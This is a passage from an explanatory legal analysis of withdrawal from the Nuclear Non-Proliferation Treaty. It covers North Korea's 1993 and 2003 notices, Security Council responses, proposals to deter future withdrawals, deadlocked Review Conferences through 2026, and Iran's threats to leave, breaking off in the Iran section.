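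The conduct of other governments does not help North Korea much either. The United States could speak only for itself in a bilateral statement, and every party to the NPT has a right to notice. The Council took note of the suspension but did not rule on its legal effect. North Korea also promised in 1994 to remain a party to the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its withdrawal was one day from completion the whole time. It could answer that the promise lapsed when the United States stopped the oil shipments and abandoned its assurances. That may be a fair complaint against the United States, but it is no reason for all the other parties to lose their three months' notice.

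North Korea's withdrawal therefore could not take effect on 11 January, and a new three-month notice period was required. On the day of the announcement, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei noted that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months, according to the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. On that basis, the letter counts as a notice, whatever North Korea called it. Two days before the period ended, du Preez and Potter wrote that the "generally held view" was that the withdrawal would take effect on 10 April, though neither the depositaries nor the other parties had issued a statement to that effect. NTI later repeated their assessment.

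The argument that North Korea is still a party starts from its withdrawal letter, which expressly declined to give three months' notice and announced a departure for the next day. If three months' notice is a condition of leaving, as Nielsen and Simpson believe, the letter could not satisfy it, even after three months had passed. ASIL, like Asada, reads the requirement as a promise, so breaking it would not necessarily keep a state in the treaty. ASIL also doubts that the law would simply delay the exit until the end of the three months, and considers an immediate exit possible.

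The facts favour the view that North Korea's withdrawal took effect in April 2003. North Korea sent its letter to the Council and to the treaty's parties, and it stated its reasons. The letter's only defect was that it didn't give the three months' notice the treaty requires, and by 10 April the other governments had had those three months. The Council even met on 9 April to discuss the matter. If the letter had given no reasons, waiting would not have fixed it. Someone who still thinks the notice void has to accept that North Korea could correct it with one more letter and another three months, which makes the defect a weak reason to hold the country to the treaty more than twenty years later.

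The defect matters for the months between January and April, when North Korea still had to accept inspection. In that period it restarted a reactor that had lain idle under the freeze, without admitting anyone to watch. On 12 February the IAEA's Board found it in further non-compliance, and the UN circulated the agency's report as *Identical letters dated 14 February 2003 from the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 2003). *The crisis in North Korea* (Carlson, 2003) attributes the Board's action to the three-month rule. But the finding did not depend entirely on that rule, because North Korea had expelled the inspectors in December, when even by its own account it had not yet left the treaty.

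### Were the reasons extraordinary events related to the treaty?

The three depositary governments, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, immediately questioned whether North Korea's reasons in 1993 were extraordinary events relating to the treaty's subject matter. Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar (1993) circulated the governments' joint statement with their *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General* of the Conference on Disarmament. The governments recalled that they had given North Korea security assurances as a non-nuclear-weapon state. They urged it to retract its notice of withdrawal but did not declare the notice invalid. Resolution 825 used similar language a few weeks later. Governments that thought the notice had no legal effect would have had less need to ask North Korea to retract it.

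One of North Korea's reasons for leaving was the Team Spirit military exercise. Bunn and Timerbaev object that the United States and South Korea had held such exercises many times, and that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. North Korea's statement answered both points. The allies had suspended Team Spirit before the inspections began and resumed it while they were under way, so it was not simply one more exercise in a series. North Korea also refused to believe that the weapons had gone, and complained that nobody had inspected the American bases. It may have been wrong about the weapons, but an honest mistake would still satisfy the self-judging reading of "if it decides".

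North Korea's complaint about the IAEA is more clearly connected to the treaty than Bunn and Timerbaev allow. They say that bias among inspectors, even if real, would not relate to the subject matter of the NPT. But Article III makes inspection the central duty of every non-nuclear-weapon state, and a dishonest inspectorate would undermine the bargain. The complaint is weak for a different reason. North Korea had accepted special inspections in an agreement less than a year old, and Blix asked for one because North Korea's own figures were inconsistent. The request was unusual, since the IAEA had never used this power before, but a state can hardly treat the use of a procedure it has just accepted as an emergency.

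In January 2003 North Korea gave other reasons. It cited two IAEA resolutions, the end of the oil shipments and American threats of "blockade" and "military punishment". It also complained that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack.

Bunn and Timerbaev say these reasons do not count because North Korea was relying on its 1993 notice, which did not contain them. That is a good reply to North Korea's own theory, but not to the view that the withdrawal took effect in April, because anyone who treats the January letter as a new notice must also count the reasons it gives. They consider the 2003 reasons inadequate in any case, but say little about why.

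The nuclear complaint is the strongest. *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, by the American research group IEER, records that the US Nuclear Posture Review of December 2001 named North Korea as a possible target. IEER considers this a violation of the Agreed Framework, under which the United States was to provide assurances against nuclear attack. A nuclear-armed state's plans for attacking a non-nuclear-weapon state are plainly related to the subject of a nuclear treaty, and they may well jeopardize the threatened state's supreme interests. The United States replied that North Korea had caused the crisis by secretly enriching uranium. The White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said that the real news had come when North Korea admitted breaking the treaty, and that its departure was secondary.

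North Korea weakened its case by adding that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons. A reporter at the UN asked Pak why his government needed to leave the treaty if it wanted only peaceful nuclear energy. He replied that it was leaving because of American nuclear threats, but did not explain how leaving would help. In February 2005 North Korea said that it had nuclear weapons, and in October 2006 it tested one. If it was already planning to build them in January 2003, it misled the other parties about its purpose. But Article X.1 requires a state to describe the events that led to its decision, not what it will do afterwards. A government that feared nuclear attack and wanted a deterrent would also fit the clause better than one that wanted to generate electricity.

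Ahlström finds none of North Korea's arguments persuasive, but does not deny on that ground that it used the withdrawal clause. ASIL likewise holds that the truth of the allegations is not the test. If only the withdrawing state may judge its reasons, North Korea's were sufficient in both 1993 and 2003. If other governments may also assess them, the 1993 reasons probably fail, but the 2003 reasons are at least arguable because of the nuclear targeting.

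### Can a state already in breach use the clause?

North Korea was refusing inspections when it gave notice in 1993, and it had expelled the inspectors when it announced its exit in 2003. The first official finding of non-compliance came on 1 April 1993, after the notice, but the refusals behind it had begun before the notice. Both the refusals and the expulsion breached the safeguards agreement. Whether North Korea had also broken the ban on making weapons was less certain in 2003. Many governments believed it had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but there was no public proof.

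A principle of international law bars a state from profiting from its own wrongdoing. In 1997 the International Court of Justice applied it to Hungary, which had abandoned work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia and then tried to end the project's treaty because Czechoslovakia had diverted the river. The court held that Hungary's own earlier breach had prejudiced its right to terminate the treaty. By analogy, North Korea could not obstruct inspections, provoke a confrontation with the IAEA and then cite that confrontation as the extraordinary event justifying its withdrawal.

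The analogy is imperfect, however, because Hungary relied on general rules about another party's breach and about changed circumstances, while North Korea used a right written into the treaty. Article X.1 gives that right to "each Party" and does not restrict it to parties in good standing. Someone would also have to apply such a restriction. The IAEA's Board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but its members are government representatives who decide by vote. If the Board's findings could block withdrawal, a majority could keep a state in the treaty. A state that leaves also remains responsible for what it did as a party, so other states can hold it to account without denying its exit.

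A narrower version of the objection is that North Korea acted in bad faith because it gave notice to avoid a special inspection. The timing supports this, since the Board had demanded the inspection two weeks earlier. But good faith mainly excludes pretexts, and North Korea openly named the inspection demand as one of its reasons. Its conduct was a serious breach of the safeguards agreement and makes its stated reasons look worse, but little in the text of the NPT supports the claim that a violator cannot leave.

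### Did the safeguards agreement lapse too?

Under Article 26, North Korea's safeguards agreement stays in force for as long as North Korea is party to the NPT. The IAEA concluded in 1993 that the agreement therefore continued for three months after a notice of withdrawal. In 2003 North Korea declared itself "totally free" of the agreement with immediate effect. If its withdrawal from the NPT took effect on 10 April 2003, the agreement ended that day.

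The difference affects whether North Korea broke safeguards rules that spring. By early April it had reportedly begun to move spent fuel rods from storage at Yongbyon to the plant that could extract their plutonium. North Korea had produced the fuel while it was a party to the treaty, and the IAEA had monitored the rods under the freeze. If the agreement ended on 11 January, North Korea broke no safeguards rule by moving the rods without inspectors. If it ended on 10 April, only what North Korea did before that day was a breach. If North Korea is still a party, it has been in continuous breach for more than two decades.

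Article 26 does not require a state that leaves the treaty to keep under inspection what it acquired as a party, and the wording is hard to read any other way. One could argue that the state should do so anyway, because other governments helped it or tolerated its programme on that understanding. An older safeguards agreement might have revived when North Korea left in 2003. The IAEA had safeguarded the country's Soviet-supplied research reactor since 1977, before it joined the NPT, and NPT safeguards agreements normally suspend earlier ones only while they are themselves in force. But even if the older agreement did revive, it would not have covered the larger reactor that North Korea built itself, or the plant where it separated plutonium.

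### Why nobody has ruled

The NPT has no court and no clause that sends disputes to one, and North Korea has not agreed to let the International Court of Justice hear a case about its withdrawal. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on the withdrawal, as it did on the legality of nuclear weapons, but has not.

The Security Council could have acted without deciding whether the withdrawal was valid. ASIL pointed out in January 2003 that the Council could treat even a proper withdrawal as a threat to peace, given North Korea's other conduct. But China and Russia opposed the Council's involvement, the war in Iraq had divided its members, and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT, held a seat. North Korea had said it would regard sanctions as a declaration of war. Du Preez and Potter write that the United States helped get the subject onto the agenda before the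 notice period ended but did not press for action. China blocked a critical statement on 8 April. The Council met in private the next day, and its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern".

The depositaries had questioned North Korea's reasons within three weeks in 1993, but they issued no joint statement in 2003. They had no authority to rule on the withdrawal, but they could have said how they regarded it. Because they did not, other governments had no joint position to adopt or oppose. Individual officials described the withdrawal differently. On 10 January the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, spoke of North Korea's announcement that it "intends to withdraw", while Fleischer said that it would no longer belong to the treaty. A spokesman for the UN Secretary-General regretted "its withdrawal" and urged North Korea to reconsider.

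North Korea did not attend the 2005 Review Conference, the first after it announced its withdrawal. The chair set its nameplate aside, which let the conference begin without declaring whether North Korea was still a party to the treaty. UN documents continued to list it as a party, with a note that its status was uncertain.

The International Peace Institute gives several reasons for this reluctance. If North Korea ever returned to the treaty, governments would find it convenient never to have recorded a withdrawal that others could cite as a precedent. If they accepted that it had left, they would have to either punish it for using a right that the treaty grants or do nothing, which would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. They would also have to acknowledge a new kind of nuclear-armed state, one that had promised not to build the bomb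 and then left the treaty. These policy reasons explain why even the governments that condemned the withdrawal most strongly have not wanted a clear answer, but they do not show that the withdrawal was invalid.

The parties came closest to an agreed position in the Six-Party Talks, in which China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States negotiated with North Korea. In a Joint Statement of 19 September 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and programmes and returning to the NPT and IAEA safeguards. The United States affirmed that it had no nuclear weapons in Korea and no intention of attacking North Korea. "Return" suggests that North Korea had left, and two of the NPT's three depositaries joined in the statement. But the word could also mean a return to compliance. A year later, in Resolution 1718, the Security Council combined both ideas by demanding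 that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty.

The parties to the Joint Statement soon disagreed about when North Korea would get the light-water reactor it wanted, and North Korea stayed away from the talks because of American action against a bank in Macao that held its funds. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. An agreement in 2007 closed the facilities at Yongbyon for a time, but North Korea restarted its programme and tested another bomb in 2009. The International Peace Institute observes that the promise to return to the NPT had meanwhile become something North Korea could trade for reactors and security guarantees.

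North Korea's position has since hardened. During the 2026 Review Conference, which opened in New York on 27 April, South Korea and France hosted a meeting on the North Korean challenge to the treaty. North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, responded that the NPT did not bind his country "under any circumstances", according to The Korea Herald's *North Korea says it is not bound by NPT*. He said that North Korea's constitution established its legal status as a nuclear weapons state, and that outside efforts to make it comply with the NPT violated the spirit of the treaty. He also accused the United States and others of breaking the NPT by neglecting disarmament, extending nuclear protection to allies and sharing nuclear submarine technology. *North Korea says it's not bound to any treaty on non-proliferation* (Gokmen, 2026) quotes his complaint that the conference had become a place of "malicious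 accusation against the sovereign states".

North Korea's appeal to its constitution is irrelevant to the dispute, because a state cannot use its domestic law to escape a treaty. If North Korea is outside the NPT, it can criticise the parties' behaviour, but it has no right under the treaty to demand that they comply with it. Press reports of Kim's statement give different dates for the departure. The Korea Herald says North Korea declared its withdrawal in 1993, whereas The Straits Times' *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports that it threatened to leave that year and formally left in 2003.

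In September 2026 Vice Foreign Minister Kim Son-gyong told the UN General Assembly that North Korea's nuclear status was permanently fixed "both physically and legally", as summarised in The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026). China, one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, has kept to general terms. Asked about North Korea's denuclearization, its embassy in Seoul referred to Ambassador Dai Bing's remarks of 26 November that China's position had not changed and that all must uphold the treaty's authority, continuity and integrity, according to a newspaper report by Kim (2026), *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*. A government can hold that view whether it thinks North Korea is still in the treaty or has left it.

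### What depends on the answer

If North Korea is still a party, it has broken Article II by building nuclear weapons and Article III by refusing inspection, and every warhead it adds is a further violation. Its safeguards agreement would also still be in force, so the IAEA would have the right to demand access to Yongbyon. But North Korea would also have the right to attend Review Conferences, where it could use the consensus rule to block any final document that criticised it, so the states that most want to hold it to its obligations might not want it to attend.

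If North Korea validly left the NPT in April 2003, its six nuclear tests did not breach the treaty, because all of them came later. Its status under the treaty would then be like that of India, Pakistan and Israel, except that it must still answer for its conduct between 1985 and 2003, when it was a party. The Security Council's later resolutions bind North Korea whether or not it left, because their authority comes from the UN Charter.

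Other states' duties towards North Korea hardly change either. Articles I and III restrict nuclear help and supplies to any non-nuclear-weapon state, including one outside the treaty. North Korea exploded its first device almost forty years after the January 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state whether or not it is a party, and regardless of its constitution.

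If North Korea never validly left the treaty, it could return to compliance without signing again, by giving up its weapons and readmitting inspectors. If it did leave, it would have to rejoin as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which carries the same requirements.

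## What can other states do when a party withdraws?

When a party gives notice under Article X.1 of the NPT, other states can protest, stop nuclear trade with it and take the matter to the UN Security Council. The treaty gives them no vote on the withdrawal. If the Council decides that a situation threatens international peace, it may use Chapter VII of the UN Charter to order sanctions (Article 41) or authorise force (Article 42).

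### Could the Council order a state to stay?

Lawyers disagree about whether Chapter VII lets the Council veto a withdrawal. Bunn and Rhinelander argue that it does, because each party consented to Council action on withdrawals when it accepted the clause. In their view, if the Council finds a threat to the peace, it may delay a withdrawal, set conditions for it or prohibit it.

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Handl, 2010) reaches much the same conclusion from a case about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya claimed a right under an aviation treaty to try the two suspects itself, but the Security Council had ordered it to hand them over. In 1992 the International Court of Justice held, at a preliminary stage, that the Council's order prevailed over the treaty. A right to leave the NPT could presumably give way to a Council order too.

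Handl also cites two lawyers who disagree. Christian Tomuschat argues that a clause leaving the decision to the withdrawing state implies that the Council may not override that decision. Stefan Talmon argues that the Charter lets the Council recommend measures to regulate armaments but not impose them. Talmon's argument is hard to reconcile with the Council's order, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq end its nuclear weapons work and accept inspection.

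Tomuschat's argument is stronger, but accepting it would not leave the departing state free to build nuclear weapons. Even if the Security Council must let a state leave the NPT, it can order that state, as a member of the United Nations, not to build them and to admit inspectors. The state would then have much the same duties as before, on a different legal basis. But the order would need the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

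### What did the Council do about North Korea?

In 2003 the UN Security Council took no action on North Korea's withdrawal. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, China blocked even a requirement that North Korea keep complying with the treaty while the Council considered North Korea's reasons for withdrawing. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

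The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006) summarises the debate and contains the text of Resolution 1718, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in goods for its nuclear and missile programmes, and banned selling it luxury goods. It also froze the assets of people and organisations involved in those programmes and barred the people responsible from travelling. The preamble deplores North Korea's announcement that it was withdrawing from the NPT, but the Council based its finding of a threat to peace on the nuclear test and the tension it had caused.

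Three paragraphs concern the NPT. The Council "demands" in paragraph 3 that North Korea immediately retract its announcement of withdrawal, and in paragraph 4 that it return to the treaty and to IAEA safeguards. In paragraph 6 the Council "decides" that North Korea shall abandon its nuclear weapons and act strictly in accordance with "the obligations applicable to parties" under the NPT and with the terms of its safeguards agreement. North Korea must also give the IAEA whatever further access the agency considers necessary.

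Paragraph 6 gives North Korea the duties of a party without calling it one. This wording suited the Council, whose members disagreed about whether North Korea was still a party. In the same debate, the British ambassador said North Korea had broken its commitments under the NPT, the Argentine ambassador said it had withdrawn, and the Russian ambassador wanted it to return to the treaty.

The Council had worded an earlier resolution less carefully. In July 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles, it deplored the country's pursuit of nuclear weapons "in spite of" its NPT obligations. Handl takes this phrase to mean that the Council did not consider the withdrawal effective. But the matching passage in Resolution 1718 omits the phrase, so that resolution is weaker evidence for his reading.

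The verbs may also matter. Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so paragraph 6, which uses "decides", is almost certainly binding. Lawyers often treat a demand made under Chapter VII as binding too. If the demand here is binding, the Council ordered North Korea to rejoin the NPT. Handl cites the German lawyer Heike Krieger for the view that a state can be obliged to become or remain a party to a treaty against its will. North Korea has ignored all three paragraphs, so nobody has had to settle the point.

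The Council did not authorise force. The American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test* notes that the resolution requires a new decision for any further measures and refers to Article 41, which covers only measures short of force.

After the second test, in 2009, the Council repeated its demand that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, as the Nautilus Institute's *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874* shows. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* describes sanctions that grew more severe until 2017. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions. The sanctions have been costly for North Korea, but it has neither returned to the treaty nor given up its weapons.

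### What is binding in Resolution 1887?

In September 2009 the Council turned from North Korea to withdrawal in general. Heads of state or government represented fourteen of its fifteen members, with President Obama in the chair, and they adopted Resolution 1887 unanimously. The text is in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009). The White House said that it included "new provisions to deter withdrawal". The main ones are these:

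| Paragraph | What the Council does | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | "Undertakes to address without delay" any notice of withdrawal, including the reasons given | A promise about the Council's own agenda, which no other state can enforce |
| 17 | "Affirms" that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it left | Binding anyway, under general international law |
| 18 | "Encourages" exporters to reserve a right to demand the return of nuclear supplies | Recommendation |
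| 20 | "Urges" exporters to require safeguards that outlast the buyer's safeguards agreement | Recommendation |

The Council did not invoke Chapter VII. Ford, who oversaw nonproliferation policy at the US State Department until January 2021, calls the resolution non-binding, and he is right about these provisions. But an exporter can make the last two binding on a buyer by writing them into a supply agreement that the buyer signs.

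### Five proposals for dealing with a withdrawal

Most of the ideas in Resolution 1887 came from governments and experts who had been discussing North Korea's exit since 2004.

The simplest response is an automatic review by the UN Security Council. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested that every notice of withdrawal should prompt one, so that no government would have to ask for a meeting. This needs no amendment to the NPT, because Article X.1 already requires the withdrawing state to send the Council its notice and reasons. Handl thinks the idea should be uncontroversial, and paragraph 17 largely adopts it. It would probably have changed little in North Korea's case, because the Council met in both 1993 and 2003 and its members could not agree on what to do.

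Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, proposed a stronger version in 2020. As Ford explains, the Security Council would adopt a binding resolution declaring in advance that any notice of withdrawal is a threat to international peace, so that it could go straight to choosing measures the next time a state gave notice. Goldschmidt also offered an alternative that would apply only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation of its safeguards obligations.

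Neither version would require an amendment, but in both the Council would be making general law instead of responding to a particular crisis. It has done this before, for instance when it imposed counter-terrorism duties on all states after the attacks of September 2001. Handl expects this to be highly controversial here. The broader version also seems hard to defend because it would treat the use of a treaty right as a threat to peace whatever the state's reasons, a problem the narrower version mostly avoids.

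The second proposal is to inspect a state as soon as it gives notice. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General, made up of former ministers and presidents, recommended "immediate verification" of the state's compliance, with the Security Council ordering it if necessary. This needs no amendment either, because the IAEA can already request a special inspection during the notice period. If the state refused, as North Korea did in 1993, the Council could order it to give access.

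The three-month notice period would leave little time for an inspection, though. In North Korea, the IAEA formally requested a special inspection about nine months after its first inspections began. Inspectors with only three months might find an undeclared building but fail to establish what had happened inside it.

Some have suggested going further and requiring a state to prove its full compliance before it may leave. Germany proposed in a 2004 paper to a preparatory meeting, quoted by Bunn and Rhinelander, that a state should be unable to withdraw if it "is or is alleged to be" in non-compliance. These ideas would add a condition that Article X.1 does not contain, so they would need an amendment, or at least an interpretation that all the parties accepted. The word "alleged" is a particular problem, because a government could keep a rival in the treaty by accusing it.

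Several governments have made the third proposal, that safeguards should continue after withdrawal. Germany wanted all nuclear equipment, technology and know-how that a state obtained through its membership to remain under safeguards and in peaceful use forever. Luxembourg suggested covering all of a state's existing nuclear materials and facilities, which would include those it had built itself. In 2008 the United States and South Korea asked the Council to ensure that safeguards continued in any state that left.

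Other states cannot easily keep safeguards in place after a party leaves the NPT, because the party's safeguards agreement ends when it withdraws. Handl considers it "legally problematic" for the other parties to extend the agreement's duties simply by declaring that they continue, and he finds it hard to say what the Vienna Convention's protection of existing legal situations would mean in this case.

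An exporter can avoid the problem by making permanent safeguards a condition of sale, as the Council urged in paragraph 20. Goldschmidt wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting states coordinate their rules, to require this for every transfer. That would require no amendment, but it would cover only what a state had imported and any weapons-usable material it produced with those imports. Safeguards on a factory the state had designed and built itself would need either a binding order from the Council or the state's agreement.

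France made the fourth proposal in 2004, arguing that a state leaving the NPT should give up the nuclear materials, facilities, equipment and technology it had acquired from others while it was a party. The 2008 American and South Korean paper likewise called for the withdrawing state to return or eliminate what it had obtained, and for all states to stop nuclear cooperation with it.

A good argument for this rule is that the suppliers sold these goods to a state that had promised to use them peacefully and under inspection. Bunn and Rhinelander add that the rule would protect the suppliers, who might otherwise appear to have helped a non-nuclear-weapon state build a bomb, which the NPT prohibits.

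As with safeguards, a supplier can make the return of its goods a condition of the contract without amending the treaty. Under the clause that the Council encouraged in paragraph 18, the supplier could demand its goods back if the buyer withdrew from its safeguards agreement or if the IAEA's Board found the buyer in non-compliance. The second condition is useful because the supplier could act before the buyer withdrew. But a reactor that has run for years is radioactive and very hard to ship back, and the buyer can't return the knowledge it has gained.

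North Korea would have lost little under such a rule. Its plutonium came from a reactor copied from a published British design, and the fuel was probably made from uranium it had mined itself. The International Peace Institute points out that a duty to return supplies can stop a weapons programme only to the extent that the programme depends on them. The rule would work better against a state that had bought its reactors and fuel abroad.

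Finally, France and Germany proposed affirming that a state remains responsible after withdrawal for breaches it committed while it was a party. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, recommended that the Security Council affirm this in a resolution, and the Council did so in 2009. The affirmation requires no amendment to the treaty because it restates existing law. Other states can demand that the violator restore the situation that would have existed without the breach. Handl thinks this might include returning equipment in some cases. But the rule does not cover a state that obeys the treaty until its withdrawal takes effect and then builds a bomb.

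Amending Article X would achieve little, even if the parties were willing. Under Article VIII an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that wanted to keep the existing right to leave could decline to ratify. The International Peace Institute also reports that governments are very reluctant to open the treaty at all, because they fear that other provisions would come up for renegotiation.

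### Do these proposals rewrite the right to leave?

Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, oppose these measures. At the 2010 Review Conference, Egypt's foreign minister, Ahmed Aboul Gheit, rejected "attempts to impose new restrictions" on what he called an inalienable right to withdraw. Egypt, Iran, Libya and Syria argued that the proposed language would reinterpret the treaty. Their supporters see the right to leave as protection against the nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm. Ford, who disagrees, says they fear the proposals would "lock" non-nuclear-weapon states into duties they accepted in return for disarmament.

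These states are right that the added burden would fall only on non-nuclear-weapon states. Permanent safeguards, compliance inspections and the return of supplies all concern duties that the NPT imposes on them. If the United States or Russia left the treaty, there would be no comparable inspections to continue. The proposals contain no similar measures for a nuclear-weapon state that neglects disarmament.

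Supporters reply that the proposals would regulate the consequences of withdrawal, not the right to withdraw. In 2010 they consistently denied that they intended to amend Article X. Ford adds that non-nuclear-weapon states also benefit when their neighbours find it harder to build a bomb, and that many supporters want to deter withdrawal only by states that have already violated the treaty.

This reply is convincing for some of the proposals. A state can still leave if the Council reviews its withdrawal or if it must answer for earlier breaches. A clause in a supply contract binds a state that chose to sign it, although a country with few suppliers may have little choice. But the reply does not work for Germany's proposal, which would take the right to withdraw away from any state accused of a violation, or for safeguards that the other parties extend without the departing state's consent.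 And if the consequences of leaving are severe enough, a state may be unable to use its right at all, so its continued membership may not be voluntary.

Some experts have called for ending the right to withdraw. In 2009 the International Commission on Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament acknowledged that the right existed but argued that states should no longer consider withdrawal an available option. ElBaradei had earlier suggested that the ban on spreading nuclear weapons should become a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that no state may opt out of it. Handl finds little legal support for this. In 1996 the International Court of Justice avoided deciding whether even using nuclear weapons violated such a norm, so it is hard to see how leaving a treaty could violate one.

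Ford supports deterring withdrawal in almost every case, but he too opposes a complete ban on it. He thinks it is unfair to change the terms on which states ratified the treaty, and that a country facing conquest might have good reason to leave. In its 1996 opinion, the court said it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival is at stake. Ford claims that the court held such use lawful, but his argument does not depend on that claim, since a nuclear-armed threat to a state's survival would meet the test in Article X.1.

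### What have the Review Conferences agreed?

The parties have agreed on very little. The 2005 conference ended without a substantive document. In 2010 the parties adopted a final document affirming that withdrawal remained a sovereign right, but they could not agree on what should follow when a state withdrew, or on how to decide that. Handl concluded that a consensus on Article X was unlikely in the near future, "if ever".

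The conferences of 2015 and 2022 produced no agreed final document, mainly because of disputes over a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and over the Russian-occupied nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. Some governments continued to raise the subject of withdrawal. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper by eleven states in the Vienna Group of Ten, including Australia, Canada and Sweden, listed "discouraging withdrawal" among the topics for the next conference.

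That conference ended on 22 May 2026, also without agreement. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) says that its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had put forward four versions of an outcome document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, and Iran refused it. Iran also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three conferences in a row had never failed before.

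The parties also disagreed about North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* describes complaints from many delegations that a later draft had dropped a clause expressing concern about North Korea's weapons. If the parties could not agree on how to describe the one state that has announced its exit, they probably could not have agreed on a common rule for future withdrawals.

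Because the conferences work by consensus, any state that wants to keep its own exit easy can block new measures. Ford lists Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey among the governments that might want this. As a result, the parties have made only one collective statement on withdrawal since North Korea left. It dates from 2010 and affirms the right to withdraw, with no agreed consequences for using it.

### The five states that judge a withdrawal

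Because the Review Conferences are deadlocked, responding to a withdrawal falls to the Security Council, whose five permanent members are the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. Each can veto any binding measure. If one of the five left the treaty, it could veto measures against itself, whereas a non-nuclear-weapon state would need one of the five to do so on its behalf.

The five permanent members of the Security Council may also have to judge complaints about their own conduct. North Korea's strongest reason for leaving in 2003 was American nuclear targeting, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution that accepted that reason. When the Council adopted Resolution 1718, North Korea's ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, called it "gangster-like" to punish his country while ignoring the American nuclear threat. His government had broken its own promises, but a state that had complied could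 make the same objection. A state that withdrew because the five had failed to disarm could also make it, since all five would be judging their own failure.

The five also have different interests. Ford accuses Russia and China of tolerating the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies, and he expects both to fiercely oppose withdrawal by an American ally. China's protection of North Korea in 1993 and 2003 is consistent with that, although China also had reason to fear a war on its border. But Ford's own examples of states that might one day have good reason to leave are Estonia, Poland, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, all of which he imagines facing invasion by Russia or China. He defends these examples partly by arguing that a democracy threatened by a dictatorship has a stronger claim to protect itself. Russia and China would hardly accept that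 test, and either could veto a resolution based on it.

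## What has Iran gained or lost by threatening to leave?

Iran has belonged to the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state since 1970. Its politicians have threatened to leave since at least 2018, when the United States abandoned the 2015 deal that had limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in 2026, and calls to leave have since spread from parliament to some of the country's most senior bodies. As of 4 December 2026, there was no report of a formal notice of withdrawal. Iran would have a better legal case for leaving than North Korea had, but there is no public evidence that the threat has won it a concession.

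### From the first strikes to the Assembly of Experts

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because since 2019 it had failed to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency halted its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of the month. These dates come from the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

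During the bombing, Iran's Foreign Ministry confirmed that parliament was preparing a law to leave the NPT, according to the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Global's *Իրանը սպառնում է դուրս գալ Միջուկային պայմանագրից*. The law Iran enacted on 2 July only suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September, he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November, the day the agency's Board demanded regular reports on Iran's uranium.

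Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile triggered "snapback", a procedure under the 2015 deal for restoring earlier UN sanctions. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) explains that Russia and China deny the Europeans had the right to do this. Governments therefore disagree about whether the sanctions are in force.

The second war began on 28 February 2026. The first American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and the two countries again hit nuclear facilities during the war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Late in March, members of parliament filed a bill to withdraw from the NPT under a fast-track procedure. On 30 March the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, asked how Iran benefited from a treaty whose "bullying parties" denied it its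 rights and attacked its facilities. But he also said that Iran did not want nuclear weapons and would respect the treaty while it remained a member, according to a Reuters dispatch carried by Newsmax, *Iranian Lawmakers Review Possibility of Leaving NPT* (2026).

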